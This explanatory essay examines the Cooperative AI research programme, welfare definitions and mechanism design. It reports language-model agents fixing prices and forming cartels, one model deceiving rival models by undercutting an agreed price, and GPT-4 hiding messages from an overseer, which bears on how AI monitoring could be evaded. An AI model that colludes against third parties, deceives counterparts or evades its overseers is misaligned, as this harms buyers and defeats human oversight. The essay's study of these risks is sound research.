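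Dafoe and colleagues illustrate commitment with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each US state that joins promises to give all its electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, on condition that enough other states promise the same. A state that did this alone would give up its influence to voters elsewhere and get nothing back. The condition removes that risk, so a state that wants a national vote for its own reasons can safely sign early. Once enough states have signed, their separate promises have the same effect as one binding contract.

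File-sharing networks are an example of an institution. Users may at first refuse to share with people who do not share, and the network's designers can later make this a formal rule that slows down service for anyone who contributes too little. Suppose sharing lowers a user's payoff by 1, while fast downloads add 3 and slow downloads add 1. Without the rule, a selfish user gets 3 by not sharing and 2 by sharing. With the rule, the user gets 1 by not sharing and still gets 2 by sharing. The rule makes sharing the better choice for selfish users without changing their preferences.

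*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* distinguishes altruism, meaning concern for the welfare of others, from cooperation that lasts because conditions align individual goals. All these examples are of the second kind. They show that self-interested agents can often cooperate, but not that such agents will choose to when they could exploit someone instead. The conditional committer in the Prisoner's Dilemma had the same weakness.

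### Two meanings of "joint welfare"

Dafoe and colleagues claim that, for any given situation and set of agents, the problem of improving joint welfare is "relatively well defined and unambiguous". But "improving joint welfare" could mean a Pareto improvement, which leaves nobody worse off, or a higher total, which may leave some people worse off if others gain more. In their discussion of self-driving cars, they ask what congestion charge would "maximize human welfare", which sounds like a total. They then ask whether drivers could adopt joint policies that are "Pareto improving".

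Suppose a city changes the timing of its traffic lights. Anna gets to work sooner, a gain of 5 for her, and Ben waits longer, a loss of 2 for him.

| | Anna | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old timing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **New timing, no compensation** | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| **New timing, Anna pays Ben 3** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The new timing raises the total by 3, but without compensation it is not a Pareto improvement. It does pass a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain *could* compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. Anna could, since any payment between 2 and 5 would leave both her and Ben better off. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that nobody has to make the payment for the change to pass, so some people call this the "potential Pareto improvement test". Feldman adds that an actual Pareto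 improvement would get unanimous support. Ben would vote against the new timing unless Anna paid him.

An agent that bargains only for Ben will therefore refuse the change unless Ben gets more than 2 in return. A prosocial agent acting for Ben will accept it without payment if w is above 0.4, because 5w is then more than 2. If w is 1, the agent has no reason to ask for payment, since the total is 3 whether or not Anna pays. Ben might reasonably prefer an agent that bargains only for him.

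Dafoe and colleagues mention Kaldor-Hicks efficiency once, as one of the "weaker definitions of cooperative outcomes" that require a greater understanding of others. It is weaker because every Pareto improvement meets it, as do many other changes. It requires more understanding because people can tell for themselves whether a change leaves them worse off, but applying Kaldor-Hicks means comparing the size of one person's loss with the size of another's gain.

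Two other claims by Dafoe and colleagues fit only the stricter meaning. The first is that cooperation is impossible in games of pure conflict, where whatever helps one player hurts the other. Anna and Ben are in such a game if they can choose only between the old timing and the new timing without compensation. The total can still rise, so if a higher total were enough, they could "cooperate" by making Ben worse off. The second claim is that an action that costs one player something and benefits the other can create a common interest in some of these games, as Anna's payment does.

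*Open Problems* also distinguishes cooperation from coercion, because cooperation at least makes the cooperating parties better off. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' combined payoff is higher when one defects alone than when both defect, so judging by the total would count this exploitation as an improvement in joint welfare. Stastny and colleagues, who included Dafoe, cite *Open Problems* when they describe opportunities for cooperation as situations where joint action can lead to "mutual benefits".

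The stricter meaning also has problems. Stastny and colleagues describe a game in which two players can agree on payoffs of (15, 10) or (1, 11), and get nothing if they don't agree. Either outcome is better for both than no agreement, so either counts as cooperation under the footnote in *Open Problems*. But Stastny and colleagues call (1, 11) unreasonable because no impartial welfare function would prefer it. Its payoffs total 12 rather than 25, and its worse-off player gets 1 rather than 10. If payments were possible, the first player could pay the second 2 to accept the other outcome, giving them 13 and 12. Without payments, moving from (1, 11) to (15, 10) leaves the second player worse off by 1, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

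The researchers who wanted a precise definition therefore have to choose a welfare function to specify the best outcome. The Bach or Stravinsky game in the same paper shows that reasonable people may choose different ones.

Pareto improvements also become rare when many people are involved. The economist David Friedman explains in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* that the Pareto standard spares economists from comparing one person's gain with another's loss. But almost any change that affects many people harms at least one of them, so almost every outcome counts as Pareto efficient.

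This matters for Dafoe and colleagues, whose largest examples are disarmament, climate change and preparing for pandemics. A climate treaty could leave every government better off and still harm the owner of a coal mine. Unless someone compensates all such people, supporters of the treaty have to argue that its total gains exceed its losses, or count only governments as parties. Dafoe and colleagues seem to lean towards counting only governments when they write that decision makers need to agree on a "fair (enough) division" of the costs of preparing for a pandemic.

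### A bet about research

The "pro-social bet motivating the field" is a bet on research, but in context it can easily be read as applying to the agents too. Dafoe and colleagues compare Cooperative AI with research on safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness, all meant to give AI systems attributes that many researchers consider good for society. If cooperation belongs on that list, perhaps each AI system should be cooperative, just as it should be fair.

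But the list also includes interpretability, and understanding how a system works does not make the system care about anyone. The bet that Dafoe and colleagues explain at length is about research. They think useful conversations are not happening because researchers lack a common goal, a shared theory and vocabulary, and enough contact with other disciplines.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also called on machine-learning researchers to look beyond games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go, in which players cannot cooperate whatever their intentions. The paper sorted multi-agent research by keyword and counted citations. About 10–15% of the multi-agent papers that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning researchers cited were on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economists and 4% for other multi-agent researchers.

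In a February 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe distinguished cooperative skill from a cooperative disposition and denied that the programme was about "nice AI or prosocial AI". He was speaking more than four years after the paper, and as only one of its eight authors, but his remarks agree with its account of the bet.

### Norms, ethics and machines

Dafoe and colleagues also want researchers to consider how to "integrate human norms and ethics into cooperative arrangements", because machines will act for particular people and also affect others. The statement announcing their workshop in September 2020 contains nearly the same sentence. An agent that cares only about its principal would seem to have no use for ethics concerning other people.

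The best reply for the mutual-gains view is that the norms are built into the arrangements agents act under. A contract or a marketplace can forbid certain conduct, and a self-interested agent will obey the rules if it would lose enough by breaking them.

This reply covers most of what Dafoe and colleagues write about norms, but some of their examples concern the agents themselves. They suggest that people will have to decide whether machines should declare that they are machines and commit to avoiding deception. They also cite research in which designers build social rules into agents beforehand, so the agents need to negotiate less and are less likely to clash.

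A rule of this kind does not give any weight to other people's welfare, but it can still cost the principal something. Suppose a seller would accept 6 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 10. If the seller's agent can bluff convincingly that it will take no less than 9, it may get 9. If it may not lie, it may have to settle for 8. The seller is 1 worse off although the agent's objective has not changed. The rule could also help the seller, if buyers are readier to deal with an agent that cannot lie. Either way, the call for norms and ethics reaches into the agent's conduct, and neither the mutual-gains view nor the prosocial aim quite describes it. (When they discuss the field's risks, Dafoe and colleagues also ask how to test an AI agent's "coercive disposition", which comes closer to a question about motives.)

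Dafoe and colleagues' definition of the field counts machines among the individuals whose joint welfare researchers should help to improve. This need not mean that a machine's own welfare matters or that other agents should care about it, because a machine's payoff usually stands for its principal's. In their driving example, they write of gains between drivers "or the principals in whose interests they are driving". Game theorists also assign payoffs to companies and states without supposing that a company has feelings.

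The question would matter more if the aim were a higher total payoff. Suppose Ben has three agents, each of which shares his loss of 2 from the new traffic lights. Adding up every agent's payoff now gives 5 − 6 = −1, so the change lowers the total, whereas before it raised it. A principal could therefore gain influence by running more copies of an agent. Under the Pareto standard, the copies make no difference, because Ben objects to the change whether he has one agent or three.

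### The planner and the diplomat

Dafoe and colleagues describe a planner perspective, in which the aim is "some notion of social welfare for an interacting population". A planner who maximizes social welfare has a prosocial objective. In most of their examples, however, the planner is a researcher, government or institution that shapes the rules of the game, while the participants pursue their own interests.

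The *second-price auction* is a simple case. Two people want a painting, which is worth 10 to one and 6 to the other. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins but pays only the lower bid. If both bid what the painting is worth to them, the first bidder pays 6 and gains 4. Bidding less than 10 would not lower that price and might lose the painting. Bidding more than 10 would change the result only if the other bid were also above 10, and then the first bidder would pay more than the painting is worth to them. The same reasoning applies to the other bidder, so both do best to bid honestly even though they care only about themselves. The painting then goes to the person who values it most, which gives the highest total value.

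Dafoe and colleagues place auctions like this in *mechanism design*, the study of rules that give self-interested people reason to reveal what they want. They acknowledge that it has limits. Economists have proved that in many settings no set of rules can guarantee both honest reports and the best outcome, and the exceptions depend on people's preferences having a certain structure. Where no such rules exist, a planner would do better with participants who cared about the result for everyone, or who were simply honest, though Dafoe and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

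Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that AI research could improve the work of a central planner, and that AI could serve as a trustworthy mediator in disputes. A mediator would have to weigh the interests of all the parties, so here they do want a machine that aims at the welfare of a whole group. But all the parties have appointed the mediator, so they are all its principals, and it can serve them faithfully without giving weight to anyone else. An agent that Ben hires and that then gives way to Anna is different, because Anna is not its principal.

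The passage hardest to reconcile with the mutual-gains view is a footnote to this discussion. In the main text, Dafoe and colleagues write that a highly competent individual probably needs to think about the opportunities of the whole population, which helps it find changes that would bring everyone, itself included, to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes that allow no further Pareto improvement. The footnote illustrates the value of being able to "simulate the social planner" with a remark by Dag Hammarskjöld, a former UN Secretary-General. According to the negotiators' handbook they quote, Hammarskjöld thought that everyone in international relations should "speak for the world" rather than purely from national interest. Dafoe and colleagues italicize "speak for the world".

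An individual can simulate a planner without sharing the planner's aims. Suppose again that two parties can agree on outcomes worth (10, 1), (6, 3) or (4, 4). A negotiator for the first party has to think about both sides to find these outcomes, and can then argue for (10, 1). A negotiator who represents the whole world needs the same skill but might argue for (4, 4). The main text covers only the search for good outcomes, which both negotiators do.

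However, Hammarskjöld's advice is about what to argue for once the search is over. Speaking for the world is part of a UN official's job, because the official works for all the member states. But a national ambassador who follows the advice gives weight to people other than the ambassador's principal, as a prosocial agent does. The footnote therefore does concern an agent's objective, and the mutual-gains reply explains the sentence Dafoe and colleagues footnoted better than it explains the quotation. Still, one illustration in a footnote is weak evidence against their explicit decision to take preferences as given.

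Researchers who do want prosocial agents can ask for them much more directly. *You Only Align Once* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent to "maximize collective well-being", to count every person's welfare equally and to prefer being taken advantage of to taking advantage of others. It tells the agent to do this because it is right, whatever the rewards or punishments. The instructions for generating training examples call for an agent that keeps to its principles even when others exploit it, and that tries to persuade them rather than retaliating. Dafoe and colleagues, by contrast, praise tit-for-tat for being nice, forgiving and easy to understand, and also for being "provocable", or ready to answer defection with defection.

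## The claim that better cooperators benefit everyone

An agent that serves only its principal will still look for deals that help the other party, because the other party has to agree. People outside the deal don't have to agree to it, so if designers don't make agents care about them, something else must protect them. Dafoe and colleagues rely partly on rules against harmful kinds of cooperation, and partly on a general claim that making agents better at cooperating does more good than harm.

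Suppose two sellers stop competing and agree to raise their prices. Each gains 3, and their buyers together lose 8. The buyers lose more than the sellers gain because some buyers stop buying, which hurts them without earning the sellers anything. The agreement is a Pareto improvement for the two sellers, but it lowers the combined payoff of sellers and buyers by 2.

A prosocial agent might refuse the agreement. If one seller's agent puts a weight w on everybody else, the agreement scores 3 + w(3 − 8), or 3 − 5w, and the agent turns it down when w is above 0.6. But if the agent counts only its principal and the other seller, the agreement scores 3 + 3w, so the more prosocial the agent is toward that seller, the higher it scores the cartel.

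Including the buyers in the negotiation helps them only a little. They could pay the sellers 7 to keep competing. Each seller would then get 3.5 instead of the 3 it would get from the cartel, and the buyers would lose 7 instead of 8. Everyone prefers this to the cartel, but the buyers are still 7 worse off than if the sellers had never been able to collude. If there are a thousand buyers, each loses only 0.008 to the cartel and has little reason to organise a payment.

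### How cooperation can do harm

Dafoe and colleagues describe three downsides of their field, starting with harm to people excluded from the cooperation. Cryptocurrencies, hidden online markets and reputation systems help criminals trust one another. Interest groups work together to transfer wealth to themselves without producing anything. Greater unity in one country can endanger its rivals. Cooperation may also undermine competition that benefits the wider group, as when students share answers in an exam or firms fix prices.

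Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They note that simple pricing programs may not intend anything, and that existing law may not forbid what these programs do. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, add that many research questions, such as when learning systems will come to cooperate, are the same whether the aim is to achieve cooperation or prevent it.

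Skills that help an agent cooperate also help it coerce others through threats or force. Knowing what people fear helps a negotiator reassure them and a blackmailer choose a threat. An agent that learns to make others believe its honest messages also learns what makes a lie convincing. Clifton had warned that commitment makes threats credible as well as promises. *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, a post by a staff member of the Cooperative AI Foundation, accepts that these skills are dangerous but says that other AI researchers are developing them anyway. On this view, the field's job is to study the skills and encourage their beneficial uses.

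Cooperation can also depend on coercion and competition. People who sign a contract agree to be punished if they break it. Competition between groups has been one of the main ways their members learned to work together, so Dafoe and colleagues suspect that exposing AI agents to strong rivalry between groups may be a good way to teach them cooperative skills. It would probably also teach them to compete and coerce.

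### Gains to the parties, losses to outsiders

Dafoe and colleagues respond to these worries with the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which is that large increases in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare on balance if they are "broadly distributed". They offer it as a baseline and support it with two theoretical arguments and a historical one.

Some people can lose even when the effect is good "on balance", so the hypothesis depends on comparing one person's gain with another's loss. A designer who holds the mutual-gains view can build agents that don't make that comparison, but has to make it when deciding whether building such agents is a good idea.

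They first argue that greater cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a "second-order" effect. When many people gain cooperative skills, the direct benefits will plausibly outweigh the harms. But a second-order effect need not be small. In the sellers' case, the sellers gain 6 and outsiders lose 8.

Suppose better cooperative skills produce two kinds of new deal, productive deals and cartels. Both raise their parties' combined welfare by 6, but productive deals hurt nobody and cartels lower outsiders' welfare by 8. Total welfare rises as long as fewer than three in four of the new deals are cartels. If each cartel lowered outsiders' welfare by 60, total welfare would rise only if fewer than one in ten were cartels. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on the context and call it an open question. Since 2024, researchers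 have been testing how readily AI agents form cartels.

### Price collusion between language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language-model agents set prices for competing firms. In each of 300 periods, each agent set a price and then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could not send messages. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price if only the current period counted, was about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

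Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, using OpenAI's GPT-4. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level. The set that stressed profitability brought profits close to the monopoly level, while the set that also mentioned that lower prices sell more led to lower prices. The agents wrote plans for themselves, and some of these warned against starting a price war. When the researchers replaced an agent's plan with one such warning, the agent set substantially higher prices. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profitability. The average price was 1.79, and each firm earned 27.19 per period, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly.

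Under the demand formula in this experiment, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the two firms' combined profit by about 23 per period and costs buyers about 39. The agents avoid a price war, which would hurt their own side, by the same foresight that supports cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Much of the problem seems to come from understanding the other party, one of the skills that Dafoe and colleagues want to improve. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw the full record of both sellers' prices kept their prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and revised their pricing every 25 periods, ended up near the lowest possible prices. In related tests, hiding the rival's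 price and summarising the history each lowered prices more than any other single change. The results varied a lot between runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

An uncooperative rival can protect buyers from high prices. When Bichler and colleagues had a language model compete on price with a simple learning rule called coin betting, the rule kept its price a step or two below the model's and earned 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the model cut its price, and the rule's price fell too.

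Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how differences between sellers affect collusion. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
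| One larger model, one smaller (both patient) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

More competitors eventually helped buyers, though three sellers charged more than two. Buyers also did better when the sellers had unequal data. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, because giving both sellers the same information is one way to distribute cooperative competence more broadly, and it made the cartel stronger. A gap in model size made almost no difference, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

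The same pattern may exist outside the laboratory. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Keppo and colleagues, citing the same research, report that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the algorithms.

The hypothesis therefore has to mean that buyers as well as sellers become competent. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this by using language models as both buyers and sellers. Over 30 rounds, five buyers who valued each unit of metal at $100 traded with five sellers who valued it at $80, so a price of $90 split the gains evenly. The average price was $90.52 when the sellers could message one another and $87.71 when they could not, and the margins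 of error overlap. Capable buyers may have limited what the sellers could get.

But the sellers' total profit was lower with messages ($451, compared with $613), although profits varied widely between sessions. Dividing total profit by the profit per lot suggests they sold roughly 43 lots with messages and 79 without. Each lot that could have been traded but wasn't wasted $20 that a buyer and a seller could have shared. By holding out together for a better price, the sellers probably hurt themselves too.

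Agents may also betray one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, in which three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), the minimum was $2.15 for drinks that cost the models $1.50, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed. Buyers saved a cent per drink, and Sol had used its communication skills to deceive the other models.

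The outsider can even be an agent's own principal. Hammond and colleagues observe that several plans for making advanced AI safe use one AI system to check another and would fail if the two worked together. They report an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the weaker GPT-3.5. Two such systems might not have to bargain, because they could have the same goal. The mutual-gains view assumes that each agent is loyal to its principal, and this kind of cooperation violates that assumption.

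### Whether coercive skills cancel out

Dafoe and colleagues' other theoretical argument is that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who both train stay about as evenly matched as before. They argue that gains in cooperative skill add up instead, so everyone has a reason to help others cooperate better.

The chess comparison requires both sides to improve by similar amounts. In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude models trade for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, in a one-week marketplace. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a parallel experiment, run in secret, that compared people represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then among its most advanced models, with those represented by its smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model got objectively better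 outcomes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that those with the weaker one did not know they were losing out. This was ordinary haggling, and people with weaker agents may still have gained from their deals. But the difference in skill did not cancel out, and people who don't notice a disadvantage won't try to correct it.

Self-interest won't necessarily spread cooperative skills either. A seller has good reason to help its rival keep to a price agreement, but no reason to help the buyers organise.

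As Dafoe and colleagues say, the cancelling argument is strongest for coercion that only transfers wealth. For threats of destruction, they rely on deterrence. Clifton's game of Chicken gives them some support, because raising each player's loss in a clash from 10 to 1,000 makes clashes 10,000 times rarer. Outsiders are then safer too, unless a clash harms them more than 10,000 times as much as before. But this assumes that neither player commits first, that nobody acts on a false alarm and that each player can hurt the other, since deterrence doesn't protect anyone who cannot retaliate.

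Their evidence is that the world has not become more destructive since the invention of nuclear weapons, because leaders who have them treat each other more carefully. But if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for the 75 years up to 2020 would still have been about 47% (0.99^75). The record is therefore compatible with a risk that few people would accept.

### Larger groups in history

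They argue from history that larger cooperative structures seem to have outdone smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and individual animals to colonies. Tribes gave way to cities, then states and eventually globalisation.

This shows that large cooperative groups are good at surviving and growing, not that they make people better off. Dafoe and colleagues also think that competition between groups plausibly drove all these transitions. States may have become better at cooperating internally partly because they had to fight other states, and the people they conquered are evidence against the claim that everyone benefits. Size is also a poor guide to who benefits. A cartel of every seller in a market is a larger cooperative structure than any one seller, but it is worse for buyers. The argument holds only if groups grow by including the people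 they affect. A state does this when it gives conquered people the vote, but not when it only taxes them.

### Safer skills and better dispositions

Dafoe and colleagues pose their remedies as research questions, such as whether some skills favour cooperation over coercion. They suggest *cheap talk*, messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Reputation systems, trusted mediators and hardware that can verify observations may likewise help honest agents more than liars. They also ask whether joint commitments, such as contracts, are safer than unilateral ones.

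These ideas address coercion much better than collusion. Buyers cannot ignore messages that only the sellers receive. A cartel is itself a joint commitment, and trusted mediators and good reputations would help it work. To protect the buyers, somebody has to restrict cooperation or change its payoff. In the example above, a fine of more than 3 for each seller would be enough if the authorities always caught them. Hammond and colleagues list a few technical measures, such as making sellers choose from more widely spaced prices, but note that hardly anyone has studied how to prevent collusion between AI systems.

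Oversight can fail when principals want the profit. When Agrawal and colleagues told the sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their trading licences, the average price fell from $90.52 to $86.24. When they added a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that did not keep up healthy margins, the average price was $96.16, almost the same as with the chief executive's message alone ($96.26).

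Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether researchers can test AI agents for a coercive disposition and decide how AI systems should behave "with respect to deception and threats". A disposition is what an agent tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Suppose an agent could safely make a threat that would gain its principal 5. If it still refuses, it behaves as if the threat carried a penalty of more than 5, although its principal bears no such penalty. A designer who instils this disposition gives the agent a preference, or a rule that works like one, that didn't come from the principal. This is a step towards designing preferences, though a smaller one than choosing w, because the agent doesn't have to weigh its victims' welfare against its principal's. A comment on the beginner's post about cooperative AI similarly places character traits between capabilities and values.

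Behaviour alone may not reveal which disposition an agent has. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 declined to fix prices, apparently because it feared the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons. An agent that only fears punishment might collude once it thinks nobody is watching. Newer models also don't reliably behave better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in other simulations, the later Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

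Hammond and colleagues also want "cooperative dispositions", but doubt that anyone can count on adjusting agents' objectives when self-interested companies develop the agents separately. They think it may be more feasible to reduce traits such as vengefulness by changing the training data or process. A principal has little reason to object to a less vengeful agent if vengefulness mostly leads to damaging fights. But refusing to join a cartel costs the seller 3, so a seller who can choose will prefer an agent that would join, unless the law requires everyone's agents to refuse.

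Even agents that care mostly about outsiders may fail them. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and the people who use it want the highest quality. Each agent's score is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each scores 9, but an agent that drops to 6 scores 10. The other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on until both choose 0 and score 2. They could avoid this if they were able to commit to choosing 7, so they need that ability even though they already want nearly the right thing.

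## The 2021 Nature commentary and the Cooperative AI Foundation

On 4 May 2021, *Nature* published a four-page commentary by Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield, Horvitz, Larson and Graepel, which brought the case for Cooperative AI to a wider scientific readership. According to the programme entry for NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* (2020), all six had helped organise the field's first workshop the previous December, together with Vincent Conitzer, Sarit Kraus and Dario Amodei. This section relies on two paraphrases of the commentary, one from Larson's department at the University of Waterloo and one by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

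### Joint action in place of solitary systems

Shah summarized the commentary in the *Alignment Newsletter*. As he describes it, researchers who build autonomous AI systems typically leave out other agents, and the six wanted them to work instead on systems that can promote mutually beneficial joint action. He divides this work into three kinds.

The commentary's examples of cooperation between AI systems are the games Hanabi and Diplomacy, which make different demands on an agent. Hanabi players see every hand except their own and all win or lose together, so an agent has to be good at giving and reading hints. Putting more weight on its partners' payoffs would change nothing, because the payoffs are already the same. In Diplomacy, players negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and can break any promise. They need allies to advance but can't all win, so it matters whether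 an agent stays loyal when it would gain from betrayal.

For cooperation between AI and people, Shah's main example is the *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose a machine must bring the person tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the machine assigns probability 0.6 to tea. Bringing tea is then worth 0.6 on average. If the annoyance of being asked lowers the payoff by 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9, so the machine asks. The machine has no interests of its own and nothing to bargain over, so this is the vertical coordination that the 2020 paper mostly left to alignment researchers. Shah adds that with several people, the machine also needs to understand norms and institutions.

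The third kind is cooperation between people, which AI can help with by translating for them.

Larson's department, the Cheriton School of Computer Science, stressed that the work was urgent in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). AI assistants and recommendation algorithms already interacted with billions of people a day while understanding little about them. Faster and more complex systems were coming to roads, financial markets and security, where systems that engaged poorly with people could seriously damage personal and social relationships.

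### A skill, a disposition or a social goal

The ability to promote mutually beneficial joint action is a skill. In the abstract for the NeurIPS workshop *Cooperative AI*, the same six people and their fellow organisers had asked how to build machine agents with the "capabilities needed for cooperation".

But the same skill can serve different aims. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 4 for a boat, a buyer would pay up to 9, and they can't make a deal without an interpreter because they share no language. An AI system that interprets faithfully might help them settle on a price of 6, for gains of 2 to the seller and 3 to the buyer. A system that works for the seller might skew its translations until the buyer believes 8 is the lowest possible price, for gains of 4 to the seller and 1 to the buyer. Both systems promote joint action that benefits both parties, so a designer can't use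 the aim as reported to choose between them.

The Cheriton School also describes cooperative AI as "beneficial AI with social understanding" and wants AI to integrate beneficially into society. This is a social goal, since the benefit is to society at large. Less than five months earlier, Dafoe and colleagues had listed "beneficial AI" among the related ideas that might make their term less clear.

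Neither account includes much about disposition. "Social understanding" doesn't imply sympathy, since a con artist needs it too. The most natural reading is that the six wanted machines with certain skills and wanted society to benefit from them, but left open how much a machine should care about anyone besides its principal.

### Fair alignment

In the Waterloo account, the Cheriton School concludes that AI researchers will need to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians, economists and others to develop AI that "aligns fairly with human intentions, preferences and values". That hope is harder to fit into this reading, because the 2020 paper had placed alignment largely outside the field.

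"Fairly" could mean that everyone should have an agent that serves them well. This standard is demanding but compatible with the mutual-gains view. Anthropic's 2025 marketplace experiment fell short of it, since people with the weaker model got worse deals. "Fairly" could also mean that a single system should weigh the preferences of everyone it affects, which would give that system a prosocial objective.

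Recommendation algorithms show the difference. Suppose showing a viewer one more sensational video earns the platform $2, and the viewer's lost sleep is as bad for them as losing $5. The platform is the principal, so an algorithm perfectly aligned with it shows the video. An algorithm that counts both parties equally doesn't, because the combined effect is a loss of $3. In a bargain, the viewer might pay $3 for a subscription without such videos. The platform would then get $3 instead of $2, and the viewer would lose $3 instead of $5. Both are better off than if the video were shown, but the viewer is paying not to be harmed, and many people would hesitate to call that fair.

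The 2020 paper didn't exclude alignment completely either. In its extended abstract, Dafoe and colleagues want researchers to consider how machines can "adequately understand human preferences", since machines will often act for particular people. An agent that misunderstands the person it acts for will bargain for the wrong things. The Waterloo sentence may refer only to this groundwork.

The two accounts don't settle whether "fairly" was the six authors' word or the department's, or whether the commentary repeated the exclusion of alignment. Shah's summary doesn't mention fairness. Neither account explains how the six authors would want an agent to treat someone with nothing to offer in return.

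Dafoe later gave a reason for keeping the two problems apart. In his February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that alignment is not enough for good outcomes and, as a deliberately strong claim, that it may not even be necessary. If researchers had solved alignment only 90% of the way but the world could coordinate, people could agree to use AI only where it was safe. If they had solved it completely but the great powers remained in conflict, each power would have AI systems faithfully serving its side. The first scenario assumes that people can tell where AI is safe to use, which is itself hard.

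### Shah's assessment

Shah worked at DeepMind, as Bachrach and Graepel did, and noted that the newsletter gave only his personal views. He judged the programme by its effect on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and saw three ways it could help:

1. An AI system that cooperates well with any kind of agent should be less likely to fall into traps such as conflict, failed bargaining or commitment races.
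2. A system that cooperates well with humans in particular should be easier to align with its principal, and better at cooperating with other people too.
3. A system that promotes cooperation between others could help with nuclear war, climate change and biological risks.

He agreed that all three would probably make the world better, though he linked to some arguments against. He felt best about the third because it seemed to leave the most room for improvement. He thought the first two were almost special cases of it, in which the AI system improves cooperation by taking part, presumably for a principal who would have done worse. That is close to the mutual-gains view. In his second point, though, he treated understanding people as one skill that serves both alignment and dealings with outsiders, two problems that *Open Problems* had assigned to different fields.

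The same issue of the newsletter covers a proposal by Clifton that illustrates the first route. Agents can fail to reach a deal because they have different ideas of what game they are playing. In *collaborative game specification*, they first talk until they agree on a description of the game, then play an equilibrium of it. Each has a reason to describe the game in its own favour, so each must refuse to continue if the other's description is too far from its own. This rule discourages lying, but it also makes honest agents walk away when they see the situation too differently.

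Shah was less sure about methods. He reports that the commentary promotes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by interacting, as they do in Cleanup and Coins. He found this plausible but could imagine that it would be better to train a large language model on text and then use human judgments to fine-tune it to be cooperative.

That might teach agents a disposition to cooperate as much as the skill of cooperating. People judging how cooperative an agent was in a negotiation may well reward concessions over hard bargaining, even when the hard bargaining also leaves both sides better off. An agent trained on those judgments could be easy to exploit, as Piche and colleagues found one readily cooperative language model to be.

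It is also hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it is acting on a disposition or a calculation. Shah's newsletter summarizes an example from another post by Clifton. Two players repeatedly play the ultimatum game over $10, and the Responder rejects every offer that would leave it with less than $4. It may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or it may have committed itself to refusing unfair offers, perhaps because it dislikes them. Both explanations fit its behavior perfectly, however many rounds are observed.

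The difference matters when the two play a single game with no later ones. A Responder that cared only about its reputation would now accept $1, while a committed one would still refuse. A Proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 for certain, while one who offers $1 keeps either $9 or nothing. The low offer is worth making only if the Proposer is more than two-thirds sure that the Responder cared only about its reputation. Anyone who tests AI agents in repeated games to predict how they will behave in a one-off crisis faces the same difficulty.

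### Whether the skills would come anyway
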